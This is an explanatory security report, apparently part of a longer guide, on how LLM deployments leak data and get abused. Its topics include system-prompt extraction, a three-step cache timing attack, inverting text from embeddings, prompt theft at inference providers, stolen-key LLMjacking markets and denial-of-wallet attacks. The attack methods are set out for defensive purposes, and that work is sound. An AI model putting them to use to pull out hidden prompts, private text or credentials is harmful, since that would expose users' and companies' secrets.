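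A famous novel is close to the worst case, because training data contains many copies of it and models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. A model is probably far less likely to memorise an address that appears in one support ticket, and it can't do so unless someone trains it on that ticket.

The shop's developers might fine-tune a model (train it further) on old tickets so that its replies match the shop's style. The weights have no permissions attached, so every customer who uses the model has some chance of drawing out any ticket it memorised. Deleting a ticket from the database wouldn't remove it from the weights. Retrieval is safer for private records because the chat service can check who is asking before it adds a passage to the context.

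### Secrets in the hidden context

Suppose the developers put the courier's API key in the system prompt so that the model can include it in tracking requests. Customers can't see the system prompt, but the model can repeat anything in its context. A customer who asks why a tracking request failed might get the whole request back, including the key, without meaning to attack anything.

People who deliberately try to extract a hidden prompt often succeed. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024) tried simple text requests on 11 models and recovered hidden prompts with high probability. They could usually tell a real prompt from one the model had invented by comparing the answers to several different requests, since a real prompt tends to come out the same each time.

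OWASP therefore advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The chat service can hold the courier's key itself and add it after the model has written the tracking request, so the key never enters the model's context. If the system prompt also tells the model to approve refunds under £50 without a photograph, a customer who learns this can claim £49. Having the order service limit how many such refunds one account can get would help more than hiding the rule better.

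### Response times and shared caches

A model has to process the whole context before it writes its first token. Many model servers save the results of this work and reuse them when another request starts with the same tokens. This makes long system prompts much cheaper to use. But if a provider's customers share one cache, the speed of a reply can reveal what someone else has sent:

1. A victim sends text in a predictable form, with a private detail such as an order number in it.
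2. An attacker with their own account at the same provider sends the same text with a guess in place of the detail.
3. If the first token arrives unusually fast, the server has probably processed that text recently, so the guess is likely to be right.

An attacker can find a four-digit order number in at most 10,000 guesses, but a random key of 40 letters and digits has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values, far too many to try. Confirming a long text piece by piece is possible in principle but difficult, because servers usually cache fixed blocks of tokens and the attacker has to get a whole block right to see any difference in response time. Each wrong guess also enters the cache, which makes it hard to repeat a measurement to average out network delays.

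*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested real services by sending prompts from one account and then timing the same prompts from another. At seven providers, including OpenAI, the second account got faster replies, so the cache was shared between customers. After the researchers reported this, several providers changed their systems, for example by no longer sharing caches between organisations. That removes the timing difference between organisations, but some computation has to be repeated. The researchers already knew the text they were looking for, and it would be much harder to recover a stranger's text.

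A company that runs its own model server for several customers also has to choose whether they share cached work. The open-source server vLLM lets an operator attach a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's requests, and only requests with the same salt can share cached work.

### Text recovered from embeddings

To search old tickets by meaning, the shop converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 papers, lists the extraction of sensitive information from embeddings among the risks that retrieval adds. A developer might still treat embeddings as anonymous because the numbers look like noise.

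Much of a text may be recoverable from its embedding. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding. Their method embeds each guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. In a set of clinical notes, it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names, which may be what an attacker wants most.

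Thirty-two tokens are about 24 words, and search indexes usually hold longer passages, which are harder to recover exactly. The method also needs access to the model that made the embeddings, though later work has weakened this limit. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, then inferred information about the documents.

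Recovering text from embeddings may make little difference for the shop's own index. The chat service needs the original passages to build the context, so the index normally stores them next to the embeddings, and a thief would simply read them. Recovery matters more if the shop sends only the embeddings to an outside search company, believing that this keeps the tickets private.

### Logs and live requests at the provider

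The shop's provider receives the whole context on every call and may pass it on. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats with Notion AI, the assistant offered by Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Many of the people who wrote those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that another leak, at the AI service 302.ai, exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents.

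Stored prompts can leak long after the provider has answered them. Together AI kept samples of customers' requests from June and July 2026 in a private repository for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). Together AI's notice to customers, *Security event*, describes the leaked data as a subset of the prompts sent to its serverless service. Customers had no control over the credential, but they could have kept secrets out of their prompts.

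An intruder who controls an inference machine may be able to read prompts during processing, even if they are never stored. In November 2026, someone exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source model server that NEAR AI uses, and got control of one inference machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the machine processed them, including requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which is meant to keep data private even during processing. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its private chat product, but chat histories from 18 agents on an older system were taken.

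### Dragos's decoys

Customers usually learn of such leaks only if the provider notices and tells them. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found a way to detect some of them from outside. It put canary tokens, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in about two million prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every action. Because each decoy appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace its use to the model, router (a service that forwards requests to providers) and privacy setting used for that prompt, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

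The decoys exposed theft at three providers, none of which knew about it until Dragos told them. In the largest case, someone obtained a couple of hundred Amazon keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Every request from those periods was stolen. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more credentials, and tried to create new users to keep access. Decoys from two of the providers were used on the same rented server, so one attacker may well have broken into both.

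Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers turned on logging and read customers' prompts. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried them on Dragos's test servers. The same person tested a key that had come through a router, which sent some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found systems it couldn't identify on several hundred of them.

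### What the decoys prove

Nobody could guess a decoy key, so its use is very strong evidence that someone obtained the text of that prompt. Dragos's list of decoys could have leaked instead, but a thief with that list would probably have used keys sent to many providers. If the used keys were all sent to one provider in the same few periods, that suggests a leak on the way to that provider or inside it. The design provides much less evidence about what happened there.

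| What Dragos observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used keys sent to one provider | Someone obtained those requests and tried to profit from them | Who it was and how they got in |
| Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran | The thief could get requests that never reached a model | Whether the thief copied live traffic or a log of incoming requests |
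| Software opened addresses from the prompts | Some system had extracted the addresses | Whether anyone read the rest of the prompt |
| Nobody used a particular decoy | Nothing, since a thief may read a key and leave it alone | Whether the prompt leaked |

Dragos takes the rejected requests as a sign that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the provider's network. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, the thief copied the requests before the provider would have applied any storage setting. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

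Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's view that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since providers handled these alongside the decoys. Dragos could watch only its own prompts, so this is an inference, but it is a good one because a thief who could take every decoy request in a period had no obvious way to exclude customers' requests.

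The study doesn't give a useful overall leak rate. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01%, but the rate at the worst provider was 100% during those few periods. The figures are also minimums, because the decoys can't detect a thief who collects prompts without using what is in them.

#### The links that MiniMax opened

The hardest findings to interpret concern a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so even for about two-thirds of the requests marked Zero Data Retention or "no data collection". Dragos's post doesn't name the lab, but Reuters reported that Dragos later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

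MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. It had found no sign that other parts of the prompts reached outsiders, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a community news site's summary. This plausibly explains most of the visits, because security software often opens links to check for malware and can do so without showing anyone the prompt. But storing addresses from requests marked for no retention still violated that setting, and a private address can itself be a secret if anyone who has it can open the file.

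Two observations are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the secret address in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt. But a security log of addresses would have been enough, and staff investigating Dragos's complaint would have had a reason to search one. Separately, a program on a different cloud tried to download private code repositories named in prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to this lab's models. Automatic link checking doesn't easily explain that. The News International notes that MiniMax commented on neither event.

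#### What changed afterwards

After the study, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to outside providers, removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models). Some of these steps were only precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. They may not be the three that Dragos caught leaking, since neither company has published a list. OpenRouter links to Together AI's notice, and the samples stolen from Together AI included five researchers' decoys, but neither fact establishes that Together AI was one of Dragos's three.

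OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously. A company like the shop could do the same on a small scale by adding a decoy key to some of its own prompts. It could also buy directly from the company that runs the model instead of through a router, which leaves fewer places where someone can copy a request. The surest protection is to leave out of the prompt any data the model doesn't need. The model needs the delivery date to answer a question about a late parcel, but the chat service can fill in the customer's name and address after the model has replied.

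### A key in a sample configuration file

The CNCF post on language models in Kubernetes gives an example of a leak that seems to need no attacker. A user asks for a sample configuration file, and the model's reply includes an OpenAI-style API key and an access token for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The post treats this as a leak of credentials that the model either memorised in training or copied from the system prompt or internal documents.

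A third explanation is that the model made up the keys. Configuration files usually contain keys, so a model writing a realistic file will include some. The visible parts of the keys in the post begin "abc123" and "AbCdEf", which look much more like placeholders than random characters. The example therefore shows what a leak could look like, but not that one happened.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), by Huang, Li and colleagues, suggests that the same code-completion tools produce both real and invented keys. The researchers deleted the credentials from public code files and had the tools fill the gaps. The tools returned some exact strings from their training data along with other strings in the right format, and two of the credentials still worked.

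A developer who finds a key in a reply can usually narrow down where it came from:

- **Copied from context.** The chat service can search the logged context for the exact string. If the string is there, the model almost certainly copied it, and the developer has to revoke the key and remove it from the prompt or document.
- **Memorised.** If the string isn't in the context, the developer can ask again in fresh conversations with different wording. A random key that keeps coming back unchanged is probably memorised. The test can mislead, because models also memorise the dummy keys in published manuals. Searching public code for the string helps to separate the two.
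- **Invented.** A made-up key tends to change between attempts, and it often has the wrong length or an obvious pattern. Some formats also have a built-in check. The last six characters of a modern GitHub token are a checksum, computed from the rest, so an invented token has only about a one in four billion chance of passing.

None of this shows that a key still works. The company that issued the key can check whether it does, and the developer can check the shop's own keys against its secrets store. Trying a stranger's key is a bad idea because it may mean accessing an account without permission.

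### What output filters catch

CNCF recommends filtering a model's output in a gateway in front of the model, for the same reason that companies remove secrets from logs. The simplest filters look for known patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of many API keys. Others flag long, random-looking strings or compare the output with a list of the company's secrets.

A pattern filter would catch both keys in CNCF's example, whether or not they were real. This is mostly an advantage, because the filter can act without determining where a key came from. It could replace each key with a label such as "your key here", and the user would still have a usable sample file. Filtering does more harm in a coding assistant, where long random-looking strings are often harmless identifiers and replacing them would break the code.

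Filters miss secrets that have no distinctive form. A password such as "Summer2026!" has no fixed prefix and isn't long enough to look random. A list of known secrets would catch it, but not if the model puts spaces between the characters, encodes it or splits it over two replies. Customers' addresses and unannounced plans are even harder to filter, because the same sentence may be fine for one reader and confidential for another. When the shop's assistant gives a home address, the filter would need data on whose address it is and who is asking. The permission check at retrieval already has that information, so it is a better place to stop the leak.

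A filter on replies also can't affect copies made earlier. By the time the gateway checks the answer, the provider has received the whole context, and any cache or log on the way may hold it too. Such a filter would not have protected any of Dragos's stolen requests, because the thieves took the text on its way in. A second filter on outgoing prompts would help, and it could remove an API key a customer has pasted into the chat box. But the gateway then handles every prompt and reply in readable form, and if it logs them to help developers tune the filters, the shop has one more store of conversations to protect.

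## Leaked credentials and stolen model access

An AI feature usually needs two kinds of credential. The shop's chat service sends the model provider a key with every call, and the provider bills the shop for any use of that key. The service also holds tokens that let it act in other systems, such as the order service or the courier's website. Both are usually bearer credentials, so a copy works as well as the original.

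Stolen model keys are easy to sell to strangers because a buyer who wants a given model can use anyone's key to it. The value of a token for another system depends on what it gives access to. A thief may spend months trying to get a token for a bank's customer records but have no use for one that only gives access to a small shop's delivery notes. Some credentials give access to both models and data, for example when a provider stores a customer's uploaded files under the same account that pays for the customer's model calls.

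### Lifetime and scope

A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, which can take years. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), over 64% of the leaked credentials that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The share had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners disabled fewer than one in ten of the surviving credentials that year. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, says keys get copied into build systems, container images and other teams' code. Revoking a key could break any of these, so many companies leave it active.

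A short-lived token limits a thief to what they can do before it expires. Thieves have run up more than $100,000 in model charges in a day. At $100,000 a day, a token that lasts 15 minutes is worth about $1,000 of model use, which is too little to run a resale business on. But expiry doesn't help much if the thief can keep getting fresh tokens, for example by controlling the machine that receives them.

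A credential's scope, meaning what it may do, matters as much as its lifetime. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports a case from FortiGuard Labs in which an attacker used a long-lived Amazon cloud key with full administrator rights to run paid models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, at the victim's expense. A one-hour lifetime would have helped little, because an administrator can easily create another account with its own key within an hour. A key that could only call one model would have kept the attacker out of the rest of the cloud account, though the attacker could still have run up a bill for that model.

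The shop's tokens inside its own cluster are already short-lived, but an outside model provider may accept only a long-lived key. In that case the shop can restrict the key to the models it uses, cap spending on the key and replace it on a schedule.

### Public Google keys that came to open Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. It instructed developers who wanted a Google map on their website to paste a key into the page, where any visitor could read it. The key identified which project to bill. Google repeated this advice in the security checklist for Firebase, its platform for app developers. The advice was sensible while the keys gave access only to services like maps.

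Google then let the same keys authenticate to Gemini, its family of AI models. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, which Leon wrote for the security company Truffle Security, reports that when someone enabled the Gemini API in a Google Cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini. These included any keys already published in web pages, and Google showed no warning and sent no email. For example, a developer might have published a Maps key three years before a colleague enabled Gemini for an internal prototype. From then on, anyone who copied the key from the page could read files the company had stored through the Gemini API or run models at the company's expense. They could also use up the company's quota, which would stop its own AI features from working.

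Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that worked with Gemini. According to Willison (2026), Truffle tested the keys by requesting a list of available models. A successful reply shows that Gemini accepted the key, but not that the key exposed any private files. The keys' owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

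The archive covers only part of the web and leaves out mobile apps, which can also contain keys. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the mobile security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, including more than 35,000 different keys. That count covers all types of Google keys, so it doesn't measure how many could access Gemini.

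| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the problem to Google |
| 25 November | Google replies that the behaviour is intended |
| 2 December | After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassifies the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and asks for the full list of keys |
| 12 December | Google shares a plan and has begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini |
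| 13 January 2026 | Google classes the flaw as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ" |
| 19 February | The 90-day disclosure period ends before Google has fixed the root cause |
| 7 May | Google starts blocking dormant keys |
| 19 June | The Gemini API starts rejecting unrestricted keys |
| September | Google's planned date for the Gemini API to reject all standard keys |

Leon had estimated that an attacker could run up thousands of dollars a day on one account. Some of the bills developers later reported were much larger. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a bill of $82,000 within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. A Canadian small-business owner described a $10,000 bill, and a developer said that an attacker had run up $1 million. These are victims' own accounts, from Reddit, an email and a chat channel. They show that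 stolen Gemini keys can be very expensive, but not that each key was originally a harmless Maps key.

#### The replacement of the old keys

Google's replacement is a new credential called an auth key. According to Google's documentation, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), each auth key is tied to a service account and restricted to Gemini by default. Google also promises to block leaked auth keys quickly. A Maps key can therefore stay in a web page, and enabling Gemini in the same project no longer gives that key access to Gemini.

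Google confirmed on its developer forum that the Gemini API had stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June. Before the change, one customer who had received Google's warning about an unrestricted key checked the credentials page of every project in the organisation and still couldn't identify the key, according to the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026"*. A company that can't identify a key can't easily tell whether it is public either.

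It is unclear whether Google carried out the September step, because the statements about it are plans made beforehand. Google's documentation gave September as the date, while a reply in the forum thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration* put the cut-off after September. Google also had a reason to delay, because a developer complained in the same thread that the Gemini API was rejecting every auth key on the account. If Google did postpone the step, the original problem is still mostly solved, since the June change already blocked unrestricted keys. However, an old key explicitly allowed to use Gemini would still be dangerous in a public page.

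### Privilege escalation or customer misconfiguration

Google first treated the exposed keys as the customers' responsibility, and that position has some merit. Customers could always restrict a key to particular services, and a key restricted to Maps would not have given access to Gemini. Google's console also displayed a warning about unauthorised use beside unrestricted keys, and the customer's own staff enabled Gemini in the project.

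Leon argues that this is privilege escalation because of the order of events. The key was harmless when the developer published it, somebody then enabled Gemini, and the developer never learned that the key could now do more. I think the best argument for this view is that both employees could have followed Google's instructions and still exposed the company. The developer put the key where the Maps documentation said to, and the colleague who enabled Gemini may not have known the key existed.

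The argument is weaker for a key that someone created after enabling Gemini and left unrestricted despite the warning. Leon counts that as an insecure default. A key made for Gemini and pasted into a web page by mistake is an ordinary leak. Truffle Security's test couldn't separate these cases because it checked only whether Gemini accepted the key. Truffle Security later wrote that many of the keys, not all, dated from years earlier. All 2,863 keys were exposed, but probably fewer gained privileges after they were published.

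Google's eventual decisions support Leon on the main point. Although Google had an interest in blaming customers, it adopted the term "privilege escalation" and changed how its keys work. The shop's order-status page gained the right to issue refunds in a similar way, but the shop's developers made that change themselves. Google's system automatically gave new permissions to every unrestricted key in a project, which is why so many competent companies missed the change.

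### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves targeted tokens for other systems and stole data from customers of Salesloft, a sales-software company. Its Drift product includes an AI chat agent, which many customers had connected to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without receiving the user's password. The application receives an access token, which usually expires quickly, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

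The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that the thieves obtained both kinds of token and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves queried customers' Salesforce records and exported large amounts of data, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves' main purpose was to collect credentials.

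People paste passwords and keys into support cases when something isn't working, so those cases are a good place to look for credentials. The shop's archive of old tickets probably contains some too. A thief who steals one token can therefore find credentials unrelated to the chatbot, and revoking the original token doesn't disable them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have ended the theft sooner, since anyone holding a refresh token can keep getting new ones. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

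The breach illustrates a risk of adding AI features from outside suppliers more than a weakness in language models. The attackers didn't need to deceive the chatbot's model, and they didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A conventional sales tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. Each customer gave Drift access to its own records, so Drift held tokens that gave access to data at hundreds of companies. A customer could have protected its own cloud perfectly and still lost the data. Its best defence would have been to limit what the Drift token could read, for instance by excluding old support cases if the chatbot didn't need them.

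### LLMjacking and the supply of keys

The cloud-security company Sysdig defines LLMjacking as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers published the first documented cases in mid-2024. Criminals have since developed a trade in finding keys, checking which can run models, and reselling the access.

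Public code is one source of leaked keys. GitGuardian, which scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in commits from 2025, 81% more than in 2024. These made up about 4.5% of the 28.65 million new secrets it found for all services.

The 81% figure probably overstates the real growth. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during 2025, many of them for AI services, so some keys it would previously have recorded as generic now count as AI keys. Developers also published 42.7% more commits than the year before, so AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%, and the new detectors may explain some of that increase too.

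The growth rate for all secrets is less certain. GitGuardian reports 34%, which implies about 21.4 million secrets in 2024. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23,770,171 for that year, which would make the increase about 21%. Perhaps GitGuardian recounted 2024 using its newer methods. By either figure, secrets increased more slowly than commits. *API Secrets* describes such numbers as a vendor's measurement, not a census, because they depend on what the detectors cover, how the company handles duplicates and whether it checks that a key works.

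GitGuardian did check whether secrets worked in a smaller count, which covered configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It found 24,008 different secrets and verified that at least 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked at the time. Some kinds of secret can't be tested automatically, so the true number may be higher. GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast* lists the most common types as Google API keys, at 19.2%, and PostgreSQL connection strings, at 14%. As with the Maps keys, people can leak a credential by following official instructions, because many setup guides show users how to put a key directly into the configuration file, which they may then publish with the rest of their code.

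AI coding tools seem to have increased the number of leaked credentials for a while. In 2025, 3.2% of the public commits co-written by Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The difference had nearly disappeared by December. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human-written ones, so they had more room for mistakes.

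*Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports finding 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services, including cloud and payment services, in live web pages. About half of the exposed credentials disappeared within two weeks of the researchers' disclosures. This is a much better response than in GitGuardian's figures for old leaks, but deleting a key from a page doesn't disable the copies that others have already taken.

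| Count | Number | Did the keys work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-service secrets in public GitHub commits, 2025 (GitGuardian) | 1,275,105 | Unknown for most |
| Secrets in public MCP configuration files, 2025 (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | At least 2,117 did |
| Google keys that open Gemini, November 2025 web archive (Leon) | 2,863 | All did when tested |
| Keys to 14 services in live web pages (*Keys on Doormats*) | 1,748 | All did when tested |

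These numbers can't be added together or used to rank the sources, because they cover different services and the same key may appear in several counts. A few thousand working keys may be more useful to an attacker than a million untested strings.

### Checking and reselling access

A valid stolen cloud key may not give access to AI models, so criminals test for this separately. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes criminal tools that work through lists of Amazon cloud keys, identify the account each belongs to, try Bedrock in several regions and save the keys that succeed. One platform had its own display for Bedrock access, with a button to copy the credential. McCloskey inferred this from the platform's browser code and hadn't seen the platform active in Amazon's cloud. The design suggests that its makers expected buyers to want model access in particular.

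Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated across several cloud and model providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the attacker turned on a cloud provider's language-model service that the victim had never enabled. A company without any AI features can therefore suffer LLMjacking if its cloud account lets anyone with enough permission switch on an expensive service. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of such a service as a critical security incident.

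*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports charges of over $100,000 in a single day and a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, at least 17 a second. Companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss than a small one, so these figures are a better guide to how bad LLMjacking can get than to what it usually costs.

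Specialists then resell the access through gateways that Google calls "LLM Mixers". These combine many stolen keys behind one address, so customers may not notice when a key stops working. One such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. It would have had to sell more than 16,000 months of access to collect that much, but a thief can profit while earning far less than the victim loses.

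Some attackers also try to evade the victim's controls. One created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft had cost. This required permission both to create accounts and to run models, which is another reason to keep those permissions separate. Google also recommends restricting keys by model and usage, setting spending caps and using login methods that resist phishing. Spending caps limit the bill when a theft goes unnoticed, though they don't stop it.

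Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking. This seems plausible, since a thief can steal a lot of model access in one night and sell it for substantial sums. However, Google sells both cloud services and security, and a forecast based on its own investigations is weak evidence of how common either crime is overall.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

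Criminals can sometimes gain access to a model without stealing a key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that mainly targeted model servers left open to the internet without a login. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, ran honeypots (decoy systems made to look like exposed AI servers) between December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days.

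They divide the campaign into three parts:

- **Scanner.** A network of automated programs searched the internet for open model servers and MCP servers.
- **Validator.** Machines linked to a site called silver.inc tested the servers, recorded which models they offered and assessed the quality of the replies.
- **Marketplace.** The same site sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

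The validator is more strongly linked to the marketplace than either is to the scanner. Cohen and Fogel tied the testing machines to silver.inc, and they attribute the site to someone using the alias "Hecker", whose name appeared on its administration panel. They link the scanner partly by timing, because tests typically followed scans by two to eight hours. They acknowledge that silver.inc may have been watching public scan results, in which case the scanner's operators could have been unrelated to the business.

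The longer report by Cohen and Fogel attributes the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers, not just this campaign. By late January, about 60% of the traffic came from a separate effort to find exposed MCP servers. Honeypots record attempts, so the total doesn't show how many real companies lost money or how much access silver.inc sold.

The search for open MCP servers may be a more serious threat than the search for open model servers. An open model server gives a stranger free computing and perhaps some stored conversations. An open MCP server may also hold tokens for files, databases or a Kubernetes cluster, which a stranger can use through the server without seeing them.

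Requiring a login on every model server and keeping MCP servers off the public internet would stop most of these attacks. The shop could easily do both for its internal systems. Its customer chat is harder to protect because strangers are supposed to use it. Cohen and Fogel also list public chatbots without a login or rate limits among the targets. For services that have to stay open, they recommend rate limits, usage caps and monitoring.

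## Denial of service and runaway cost at model endpoints

An attacker who can't steal anything through an AI feature may still be able to disable it or run up its owner's bill. Answering one chat message takes far more computing than serving an ordinary web page, and the amount varies widely between messages. A denial-of-service attack exhausts or crashes a service, making it unavailable or unusably slow. A denial-of-wallet attack causes ruinous charges on a service billed by use, even if the service stays available. OWASP groups both under "unbounded consumption".

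| Attack | What the attacker sends | What gives out | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | A great many ordinary requests | Connections or computing capacity | Slow replies, or none |
| Costly requests | A few requests that each take a lot of work | The model server's time and memory | Slow replies although traffic looks normal |
| Crashing | An input that triggers a bug | The server program | No replies until it restarts |
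| Denial of wallet | Any requests that run up charges | The budget | Possibly nothing |

The same requests can have different effects depending on who runs the model and who pays for it. If the shop runs its own small model server, a handful of very long requests may slow the assistant for everyone. If it buys from a large provider, customers may notice nothing while the shop is billed for the requests. These attacks work even when the server runs as designed, whereas crashing it relies on a bug that a developer can fix. Some bugs in model servers also let an attacker run code.

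### Hoff's economic denial of sustainability

In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, described an attack he called economic denial of sustainability. Cloud companies charge by use, so an attacker can send requests until the victim can't afford to stay in business. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009), an online discussion of the idea, quotes Hoff's warning that such requests could pass for normal use while driving costs to "unmanageable levels".

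Many people replied that this was nothing new. SensePost's *EDoS is the new DDoS ?* (2009) mentions the objection that attackers could already use up the bandwidth of anyone who paid by the gigabyte. Ramasubramanian (2010) told a mailing list that the security community simply called it DDoS (distributed denial of service). A contributor to Cohen's discussion recalled pranksters who advertised companies' toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. Hoff agreed that the attack was "not particularly new", but said that companies rushing to the cloud were ignoring it and lacked Amazon's or Yahoo's means of detecting it.

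The sceptics were right about the method, but usage-based billing changes the size of the loss. A flood of requests makes a fixed-size server fail, costing its owner business. If the service instead grows with demand, it keeps running and the owner's bill keeps rising, with no limit unless somebody sets one. According to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Kelly and colleagues later defined denial of wallet for serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use.

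Language models make the attack easier because one request can cost a hundred times as much as another, so the attacker can send far fewer requests. The requests go through the shop's own application, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen key, and replacing the key won't stop them.

The motive is less obvious than for theft, since the attacker usually gains nothing to sell. Cohen suggests an angry customer or a former employee, and Zhang and colleagues don't try to estimate how common such attacks are. The same limits also protect against accidents. The contributor who recalled the prank with sales numbers also repeated a remark, apparently from an Amazon executive, that software errors caused most sudden launches of large numbers of cloud machines. An agent stuck in a loop can now run up costs in a similar way.

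### How a model server spends its resources

A model server handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole context and calculates how each token relates to the tokens before it, a step known as attention. The server can process many tokens at once, so reading takes little time per token. For very long inputs, however, the attention calculation grows with the square of the length, so ten times as much text can require up to a hundred times as much computation for attention.

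In the second phase, called decoding, the server usually generates one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A reply of 20,000 tokens takes about 20,000 passes through the model, and each pass must read the model's weights from memory. This is a large part of why providers charge more for output than for input.

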